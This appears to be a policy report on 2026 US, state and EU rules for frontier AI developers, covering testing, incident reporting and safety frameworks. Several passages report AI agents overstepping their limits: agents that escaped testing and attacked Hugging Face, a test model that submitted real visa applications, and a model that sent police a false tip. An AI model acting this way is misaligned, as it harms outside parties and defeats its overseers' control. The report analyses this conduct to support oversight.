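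The administration has repeatedly said that participation is voluntary, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes its spokeswoman Liz Huston describing the order as a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, put the responsibility on Anthropic, saying its chief executive had told Washington that the company had built a "cyber weapon". If that was a fair description of Mythos, it would have been strange for the government to do nothing until Congress passed a law.

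Some critics accept part of this defense. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. De Mooy thinks a security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses. These critics object mainly to the lack of published standards, deadlines and appeals.

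"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of how the government treated the strongest closed models in the summer of 2026, but it does not describe the whole industry. Open-weight models are outside the federal testing framework, and many companies with less advanced models probably are too. The delays were also short, at 19 days for Anthropic and 13 for OpenAI. OpenAI has since released Astra, the first model to reach the top level on the company's own scale of cybersecurity risk, so a dangerous capability does not by itself keep a model off the market. But if officials have rejected several models, as VandeHei reports, "voluntary" is no longer accurate either. Companies might have agreed to each of those decisions, but their agreement would be little evidence that they felt free to refuse.

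### The question of legal authority

The order cites no statute, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly block any attempt to make the review compulsory without one. The order also does not specify what happens if the reviewers still have concerns after 30 days. The Brennan Center interprets it as allowing the developer to go ahead with the release, though at the risk of legal and financial retaliation. De Mooy would make release the default after 30 days unless the government could name a specific legal power and explain why it was using it.

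Export control law lets the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, so the department had a statutory basis for its action against Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the department used the law for something it was not designed to do. The directive shut out Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and a company that checked its users' passports could presumably have kept serving them. Export controls are therefore an unreliable way to protect the public from a model that is just as dangerous when Americans use it.

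The government needed no statute to ask OpenAI for a limited release, and OpenAI could have refused. But it would have been refusing two weeks after the government shut down the best models of OpenAI's main rival, so the critics do not regard its consent as free. The arrangement is also hard to challenge in court, because a company that has agreed to a request has no order to contest.

An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes between building a competent evaluator and giving someone the power to act on its findings. The NSA may be able to show that a model is dangerous, but that does not mean any agency may lawfully stop the model's release. The article recommends that Congress create a review body and a narrow emergency power that requires written reasons, strict time limits and court review. If judges applied the major questions doctrine to AI, clear authorization from Congress would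 be the only secure basis for such a power.

### Current practice against the four duties

**Risk assessment.** No federal rule requires a developer to assess the risks of its own models. The government assesses a model if the developer chooses to submit it, and the order requires only a test of cyber capabilities. The framework's broader phrase, "national security risks", may also cover biological weapons, but nobody outside the process can tell. The results go to the NSA and the other agencies involved, which share them with developers when they see fit, but not with the public. CAISI's separate agreements are also voluntary, and De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. Biden's revoked order went further by covering companies' own test results.

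**Risk reduction.** No federal rule requires developers to have a safety framework. The closest equivalent is the reported conditions for a model under review, which include secure storage, access logs and limits on staff. These would reduce the chance of theft or misuse by insiders, but they apply only to companies that volunteer and only for up to 30 days. The government has obtained more by intervening in particular cases. Anthropic improved its models' security under an export control directive, and OpenAI staged its release at the government's request. The Commerce Department and the White House dealt with the companies directly, and neither has published a standard that other developers could follow.

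**Disclosure.** The order does not call for developers to disclose anything to the public. It provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms to protect what developers give the government. Developers still publish transparency reports with new models, but federal law does not require them to. The public has no regular way to learn that a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended. De Mooy suggests publishing yearly figures on these points and promptly notifying the public whenever a review leads to a restriction. Neither would require officials to reveal how a model performed on a classified test.

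The final federal testing framework contains no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios. The clearinghouse receives information about software flaws, but participation is voluntary. The omission became noticeable after OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed intrusions by their own models. Asked about the gap, a White House official said only that the administration was still working with the industry on how to implement the framework. Neither the order nor the framework, as reported, would have required the three companies to disclose the intrusions publicly.

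## Which existing consumer, product and sector laws reach frontier developers?

Frontier developers have to obey the same consumer protection, product safety and securities laws as other companies. These laws let the government and injured people take legal action against a developer over many kinds of harm, but they rarely require the developer to assess a model beforehand or to report when something goes wrong, unless the model is part of a regulated product such as a car or a medical device. Opponents of a frontier AI statute often argue that these laws are already sufficient.

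### Consumer protection

The FTC's main power comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Even without an AI statute, a developer could therefore violate section 5 by advertising a chatbot as safe for children after its own tests had shown otherwise.

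Section 5 does not require the developer to run those tests, publish the results or report an injury. The commission has to obtain this information itself. Section 6(b) lets it order companies to answer questions for a study, even when it does not suspect them of a violation. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children. When it suspects a violation, it can send a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena.

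On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, a source told Axios. The commission also plans to make top executives testify. Two weeks earlier, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) had reported that the investigation also involves METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The demands are compulsory, unlike the federal testing framework. But federal law keeps most of the answers confidential, and the public knows what the FTC asked for only because a source told a reporter.

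A published safety framework may give the FTC more grounds to act against a developer. If a company says it will not release a model that fails a certain test and then releases one, the commission can argue that the company deceived its customers. But a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It usually gets an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and can seek fines if the company breaks that order. A Senate proposal would give the commission specific AI disclosure duties to enforce.

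State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws. A group of them sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company misled users about the safety of its chatbot. Florida goes further and wants a court to stop OpenAI and Sam Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If the court agreed, its order would control how OpenAI develops its models but would not apply to its competitors.

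### Cars, medical devices and other products

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has one of the clearest reporting rules for automated systems. Since 2021, its standing order has required makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance to report certain crashes. Under the 2025 version, they have five days to report a crash that killed someone or sent someone to the hospital, if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They must report even if they think the system was not at fault.

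If a frontier model helped steer the car, the carmaker would normally file the report. The order does not cover the same model on a driver's phone, even if it gave the driver dangerous advice.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for medical devices. A manufacturer must report within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The rules also cover some near misses, as aviation's reporting schemes do. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The FDA puts many of the reports in a public database.

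Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on its intended use, which the FDA judges largely from what the company says about it. Software sold for diagnosing depression is probably a device, while a general assistant that millions of people ask about depression probably is not. A developer can therefore usually avoid the FDA's device rules by making no medical claims, even if many people use its chatbot for medical advice.

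The Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information suggesting that a defect in its product could create a substantial hazard. But the act covers only "articles", and it is unsettled whether software on its own counts as one.

### Cyberattacks and investors

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duties are not yet in force. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, proposed a rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline for finishing it, and sent a final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. The review was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*), and CISA had not published the rule by early December. For now, only federal civilian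 agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

Once CISA's cyber incident reporting rule takes effect, covered organizations will have 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* explains that these duties apply within 16 sectors. Information technology is one of them, so large AI developers may well be covered, but nobody outside the government can be sure yet because the final text is not public. The law firm Wiley, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), advises companies to discuss the rule's scope with officials while they still can.

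Even a broad rule would leave a large gap, because the organization that suffers the attack is the one that must report it. A covered developer would probably have to report if thieves broke in and stole its model's weights. But if its model broke into a large hospital, the hospital would have to report, and it might not know what had attacked it.

Securities law already requires some disclosure from publicly traded companies. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule gives them four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule covers Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. It would also cover Anthropic after its planned stock market listing, for which the company filed papers in October 2026, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of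 AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

Investors and the public do not always need the same information. Alphabet took in about $400 billion in 2025, or more than $1 billion a day. An incident that did just over $1 billion in damage would count as a catastrophe under the frontier statutes but might cost Alphabet about a day's revenue. Alphabet might well disclose such an event anyway, given the risk of lawsuits and harm to its reputation, but it would have much less reason to tell investors about a near miss or one person's injury.

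### Injury lawsuits

People injured by an AI model can sue its developer. In a typical product liability case, they must show that the product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, and that the defect caused the injury. The threat of damages gives developers a reason to test their models and fix the defects they find. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland expects conflicts over who will pay.

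Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to go ahead in a case over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had used its chatbots heavily. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question in that case.

Lawsuits can reveal internal test results that no regulator has asked for. But settlements often keep those documents secret, and a victim must first suspect that a model was involved. If a criminal uses a chatbot to help steal someone's savings, the victim will probably never learn which chatbot it was. Damages also work poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

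### Selling to federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets rules for how civilian agencies use and buy AI:

- **M-25-21** (April 2025) covers agencies' own use of AI. It has stricter requirements for "high-impact" uses, such as systems that help decide who gets benefits. An agency must test such a system before using it, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it falls short.
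- **M-25-22** (April 2025) covers purchasing. It tells agencies to protect themselves in their contracts, for example by limiting a vendor's use of government data for training.
- **M-26-04** (December 2025) covers large language models and is mainly about accuracy and political neutrality. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a model card and an acceptable use policy.

These rules affect a lot of government work. Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, count 3,611 uses of AI that agencies had reported by April 2026, 445 of them high-impact, and name Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the suppliers. They also find that agencies follow OMB's guidance unevenly and that no statute enforces consistent standards.

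The memoranda bind the agencies, so a developer takes on duties only through its contracts and can avoid them by not selling to the government. A developer that breaks a contract may lose the business, but that doesn't help someone harmed by the same model at home. According to Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, rules nearing completion will require contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information to report breaches within 72 hours. These rules protect the government's information and have little to do with how a model behaves.

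### One injured user

Suppose a woman asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she can stop taking her blood thinner for a week before a dental appointment, and the chatbot tells her she can. She stops, has a stroke and loses the use of one arm. Her family tells the developer what happened and shows it the conversation.

| Law | Must the developer tell a federal agency? |
|---|---|
| FTC Act | No. The family can complain to the FTC, which can investigate. |
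| NHTSA crash order | No. There was no crash. |
| FDA device rules | Probably not. The developer sells a general assistant and makes no medical claims. |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | Unclear, because software alone may not be an "article". |
| CIRCIA | No. Nobody attacked a computer system, and the rule is not in force. |
| Securities law | Almost certainly not. One injury is unlikely to be material to a company of this size. |
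| Product liability | No. If she sues, the developer has to answer her claim in court. |
| OMB memoranda | No. She was not using a government service. |

The White House has made one demand that might cover the case. On October 9, 2026, its Super Intelligence Force, the task force under Jay Clayton, announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, print the full statement, which calls disclosure "not optional". Read literally, the demand would cover the stroke. But the statement does not define an incident, cite a statute or set a penalty, and it describes the duty as a matter of national security. According to Hoefer, the task force then assigned a Pentagon undersecretary to design the reporting process. Seven weeks after the announcement, Fischer and Presta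 (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

If a medical device company had built the same model into a product for managing blood thinners, and the same advice had led to the same injury, the company would have 30 days to report it to the FDA.

The frontier statutes would not help her either, because their threshold for catastrophic risk counts only the harm from a single incident, and one stroke is far below it. CSIS found that some of the American texts set that threshold as high as 100 deaths. If the chatbot gave 500 people the same bad advice and each had a stroke, these would arguably be 500 separate incidents, each below the threshold. The FDA's database could reveal such a pattern in a medical device. No federal agency collects equivalent reports for general chatbots, so the developer might be the only one able to see the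 pattern.

### Harm before a product exists

Most of these laws apply to products that people are using. That suits a product like a toaster, which can't harm customers before it leaves the factory, but a frontier model can affect outsiders while its developer is still training or testing it, or when only the developer's own staff use it.

In 2026, one of Anthropic's test models filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, Hoefer reports. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the department on October 8. The department processed none of the applications, and an official said that nobody had compromised its systems. Another Anthropic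 model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

The laws above do not appear to require a report of these events. Anthropic had not sold the product that caused them, no customer was using it, and it had not physically injured anyone. The FTC can still ask about incidents in testing, as it did in October, but any case it brought would have to rest on unfairness to consumers or on what the company had told them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents breached, and government evaluators.

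Some industries have laws for dangers that arise during production. A chemical plant must immediately report a large release of a hazardous substance, whether or not it has sold anything. For AI, the nearest federal equivalent is a set of voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October for handling incidents during training.

### The case for regulating uses

Many critics of frontier statutes accept that there are gaps but think lawmakers should fill them by regulating specific uses. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, California's first and much stricter frontier bill. Ng compared a general-purpose model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that a motor's maker cannot rule out every bad use, and that a rule strict enough for bombs would make blenders needlessly expensive.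 When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, he similarly objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Regulating uses has practical strengths. The FDA knows what a dangerous dose is, and NHTSA knows how crashes happen, so neither would need to become expert in every capability of a model. Rules for uses also apply to small and open models that fall below a compute threshold. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A law that covers only frontier developers would not cover such a worm, which supports the paper's conclusion that incident reporting should extend beyond them.

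A rule about how AI is used is probably the better remedy for the woman who had the stroke. Congress could require companies to report serious injuries linked to health advice from any chatbot, whatever its size, without having to define a frontier model or set a threshold for training compute.

The argument is much weaker for theft of model weights, accidents in testing and a developer's internal use, which may involve no regulated use. Newsom himself signed SB 53, which regulates developers, a year after the veto. Even the sector agencies depend on information that only the developer has. A medical device company that builds on a frontier model usually cannot inspect the model's weights or repeat the developer's safety tests. If the developer discovers a fault after another customer complains, none of the laws described here clearly requires it to warn the device company.

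## How far do state and European laws fill the gap?

Three states and the European Union regulate frontier developers directly, and their laws cover some dangers that general federal law misses, such as those from a developer's internal use of its own models. These laws already make the largest companies publish safety documents that anyone in the country can read. They help federal officials much less, because those officials have no right to see the confidential reports the laws require.

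| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| **Models covered** | Above 10^26 training operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, or designated by the Commission |
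| **Incident reports go to** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

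### The three state laws

The state laws put their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies qualify in California, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also claims that no existing model passes the 10^26 threshold, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 does.

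A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. But the penalty clauses in all three statutes refer only to large developers, so a start-up that trained a model above the threshold and then hid an incident would apparently face no fine under any of them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a start date of January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, and a start date 90 days after enactment. Many accounts of the law are out of date, including one from Brookings that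 still gives the earlier fines.

New York also requires each large developer to file a statement of its owners and contacts every two years and to pay a share of the new office's costs. Illinois will require a similar statement every year. In either state, a developer that does not file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Both states will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so the public can see which companies accept that the law applies to them. Filing registers a developer but does not license it, because neither statute lets officials reject a developer whose model is dangerous.

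Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, developers must report incidents from January 2027, when the act takes effect, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later. A developer that skips the audit can face the same fine as one that hides an incident.

### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months, but Attorney General Rob Bonta has been active under other laws. In February 2026 he was setting up an AI accountability program and investigating xAI over sexualized images made with its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). At the end of September his office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to its announcement,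 *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their testing environment. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

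The first major state lawsuit over an escaped AI agent relies mainly on laws that California had long before it regulated frontier models. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for a fine when a developer breaks its safety duties, while the state is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that violate other statutes.

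The public cannot yet judge how well incident reporting works. It won't know how many incidents developers reported in 2026 until California publishes its first yearly summary. Those summaries begin on January 1, 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 1, 2029.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws do. It sets a lower compute threshold and, as CSIS notes, lets the European Commission designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. The Commission could therefore regulate a highly capable model trained with relatively little compute, while the three state laws would each need an amendment to do so. The European rules also require developers to consider disruption of infrastructure and damage to the environment.

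A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the act and show in another way that it does.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The possible fines are far larger than those in the United States. A fine of 3% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

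The Commission may soon use these powers. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had already disclosed intrusions by their agents.

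European law's coverage of those events is disputed. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests. The Commission could respond that the act also requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development. If those lawyers are right, the law with the largest penalties would not apply to some of the most worrying incidents of 2026. SB 53 does require large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

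European law also does less than California's to inform the public. Brookings points out that SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, while European law has them submit such documents privately to regulators.

### What companies already do nationwide

People outside California can also read a safety framework posted on a company's website, and SB 53 has no clause limiting it to models that Californians use. Brookings argues that California has in effect set a national standard, as it did with its consumer privacy law, because most major developers operate there and are unlikely to vary their safety practices by state.

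This argument works well for documents and internal procedures. A developer trains one model and usually sells it across the country, so it has little reason to test the model more carefully for California than for Ohio. If European regulators made a company fix a model, Americans would probably get the safer version too. But the company could instead keep the model out of Europe, and the European Commission could not then stop Americans from using it.

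How much the state laws have changed is harder to say, because SB 53 largely follows existing industry practice. According to Brookings, that is partly why Anthropic endorsed the final bill. The laws may matter mainly because they make those practices harder to abandon. Unlike a company that broke the Biden-era commitments, a large developer that breaks its published safety framework now risks a fine in California, even if nobody gets hurt.

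Only state attorneys general can seek that fine. A resident of Ohio benefits from California's enforcement but can't vote for California's attorney general. If a future California attorney general lost interest in enforcing SB 53, no other state could enforce it instead. From January 2027, New York's and Illinois's attorneys general would partly make up for that by enforcing their own states' laws.

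### What federal officials learn from the states

Federal officials can read the published frameworks and transparency reports, but the more sensitive information goes to the states. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. No federal civilian agency has a similar right to this information.

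All three states may pass incident reports to the federal government, but none has to. California and Illinois officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The statutes don't set a deadline for sharing a report or name a federal agency to receive it. The sharing clauses in California and Illinois don't mention the summaries about internal use, but New York's law expressly lets its new office share them with other government bodies.

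If thieves copied the weights of a large developer's model in 2027 and used the model to disable a hospital's computers, injuring several patients, the theft would count as a critical safety incident in all three states. The developer would have to report it to New York's new office and two Illinois offices within 72 hours, and to California within 15 days. If the model was on the European market, the developer would probably have to report to the Commission's AI Office as well. But no frontier law would specifically require the developer to tell CISA, CAISI or the FBI.

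The one partial exception is that a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That authority might be the FBI, but it might also be the local police.

California and Illinois also prohibit frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff who report serious concerns to a federal authority. New York's frontier law has no such protection. A federal agency that received such a report would still have to rely on its existing powers to investigate.

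### What the states and Europe cannot supply

State officials lack the intelligence agencies' knowledge of threats. Some hold security clearances, but no frontier AI law entitles them to the NSA's test results. If the NSA learned that a foreign group was using a model to attack power stations, California's emergency office might read the developer's reassuring risk summary without knowing about the attacks. The office also could not run its own tests to check the summary, because SB 53 gives it no right to examine a model.

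A state can investigate a company through subpoenas and lawsuits, and California has used both against OpenAI. These powers may be enough for wrongdoing inside a San Francisco office, but tracing foreign hackers who stole a model's weights would probably take the FBI, intelligence agencies and cooperation from other governments. The accusation of stonewalling, if true, suggests that even a large state can struggle to get answers from a company on its own territory.

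The state laws also largely exempt federal work. New York and Illinois copied California's exclusion for lawful federal activity, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's federal contract. Only federal law could impose comparable safety duties on a model a company builds for the Pentagon.

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, so a developer operating in all of them would send roughly the same report to each. Officials would not have to piece together one incident from three incomplete accounts. The lack of a single recipient is therefore a smaller problem than it may seem, but none of the offices receiving the report would have clear responsibility for a national response. Each additional copy also increases the risk that the details will be stolen.

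### A national standard or a patchwork?

Lawyers who advise AI companies describe the same three laws differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasizes their common template. Skadden's client alert *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". OpenAI and Google did not oppose SB 53, according to Brookings, but they have pressed for federal preemption to avoid different rules in each state.

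The laws don't seem to contradict each other. A developer could publish one safety framework and one transparency report that satisfied all three, provided that it put the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, as Illinois requires. It could meet every incident deadline by following the shortest one.

The duplication is mostly administrative. By 2028 a large developer would normally send 12 internal-use summaries a year, four to each of three states, although one quarterly document might satisfy all three. It would also file ownership statements in two states and pay for an audit in one. This is inconvenient, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford it. Some venture capitalists worry that start-ups will face indirect pressure to adopt similar practices, and the cost could matter more for a small company.

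The patchwork criticism is weak against three nearly identical laws that cover perhaps eight companies. It is stronger against state AI law as a whole. CSIS notes that states have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, on a wide range of subjects. A company that sells a chatbot, a hiring tool and a medical assistant may have to deal with many of them.

The state laws may not stay similar. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation. A Michigan bill would require outside evaluation, as Illinois law does, while a frontier bill under consideration in Massachusetts would not. If several states required audits to different standards, a developer might have to pay for several audits of the same safety framework. California and Illinois have at least barred their cities and counties from adding their own frontier rules.

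CSIS sees an advantage in letting states experiment, because Congress can learn from the results. There are few results so far because California has not published its first incident summary and the other two laws have not taken effect. Illinois's audits will probably be the most useful experiment, but the first reports are unlikely before 2028.

The federal government could reduce the duplication without waiting for Congress. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with a federal incident reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. Brookings gives the EU AI Act as an example, but only federal standards qualify. A federal guidance document would be enough, even a voluntary one. Once a developer chose to follow it, failing to comply would violate state law. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept a federal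 standard only if it also required independent audits.

No current federal document seems to offer a suitable reporting standard. Neither the federal testing framework, as reported, nor the White House task force's October demand sets a clear one. If CAISI published such a standard and agreed to receive the reports, it could become the main recipient for developers that chose that option, while California and New York enforced the duty to report.

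## What would a duty to assess and reduce risk require?

Section 4(a) of the FRONTIER Act would require each large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer is large if it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The framework must cover all of the developer's frontier models and explain how the company judges whether each one could cause a catastrophe. The developer would choose its own danger thresholds, tests and safeguards, subject to minimum requirements that a Commerce Department official would write.

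### Which harms count

A developer first has to know what to look for. The bill sets the threshold for catastrophic risk where the state laws do, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable, and the incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving someone help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
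- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The bill also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source such as a textbook. A rival's foundation model does not count as such a source. But the weapons clause covers only help "that is not publicly available" and does not say that rival models don't count as public sources, so a developer might still argue that help from any free chatbot is public.

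California and New York define the weapons risk differently from the federal bill. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) both refer to "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and neither mentions cyber weapons. If a gang used a model to write software that shut down a hospital network, and its members directed every step, the clause on unsupervised conduct would not apply. As the two state laws are worded, the attack would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, however many patients died. It would count under the federal bill if enough people were hurt and the model's help was not publicly available.

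None of these texts settles how to treat a model that draws only on published facts but patiently coaches an amateur through them.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025, full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires every developer that signs it to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code has no casualty threshold. It covers more harms than a rule with one would, but gives developers less certainty about when they have looked hard enough.

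### Setting thresholds and testing against them

A developer's framework must identify a threshold, meaning a level of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. For a model with unusually strong skills in biology, one possible threshold is that beginners using the model plan a dangerous laboratory procedure far better than beginners with only a search engine. The developer then has to find out whether its model has reached that level.

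Section 4(a) does not specify where to set the threshold or how to run the test. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also leave these choices to developers, although New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each step.

The European code is stricter. Developers must define measurable thresholds based on what models can do. At least one threshold must be above the current model's level, and developers must estimate when a future model will reach it. CSET points out that developers still decide how much risk to accept. But they must decide beforehand, so they cannot relax their standards just before releasing a model.

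That protection is weaker in the US federal bill and California's SB 53, which both give a developer 30 days to publish its reasons after it makes a material change to its framework. A developer could raise a threshold its model had just crossed, release the model the next day and explain the change almost a month later.

The code also requires tests that are "at least state-of-the-art", including open-ended ones that might reveal unexpected abilities. The biology model's developer could run a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The developer would then have to work out how the ability could lead to harm, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

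Section 4(a) does not require such an estimate. A developer could comply by reporting that its model had crossed a biological threshold, without estimating how likely an attack was. The omission matters because the bill's safety standard, described below, depends on that likelihood.

### Safeguards, release and internal use

If the biology model crosses the threshold, the developer might train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or offer it only to vetted laboratories. California and New York require the framework to describe how the developer applies such measures. Section 4(a) has no equivalent item. This looks like a drafting slip, because the section refers to reviewing "such mitigation" but mentions mitigation earlier only in an item on adopting widely accepted practices. A developer would be unwise to rely on the gap, since the bill defines a safety framework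 as a plan to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. The European code also requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

Next, the developer reviews the results and decides whether to release the model. Neither section 4(a) nor the state laws forbid releasing a model that has crossed a threshold, but the developer's own framework may, and the developer must then follow it. If the framework requires only a careful review, the developer can release almost anything, so how well the duty protects the public depends heavily on what the developer chose to write.

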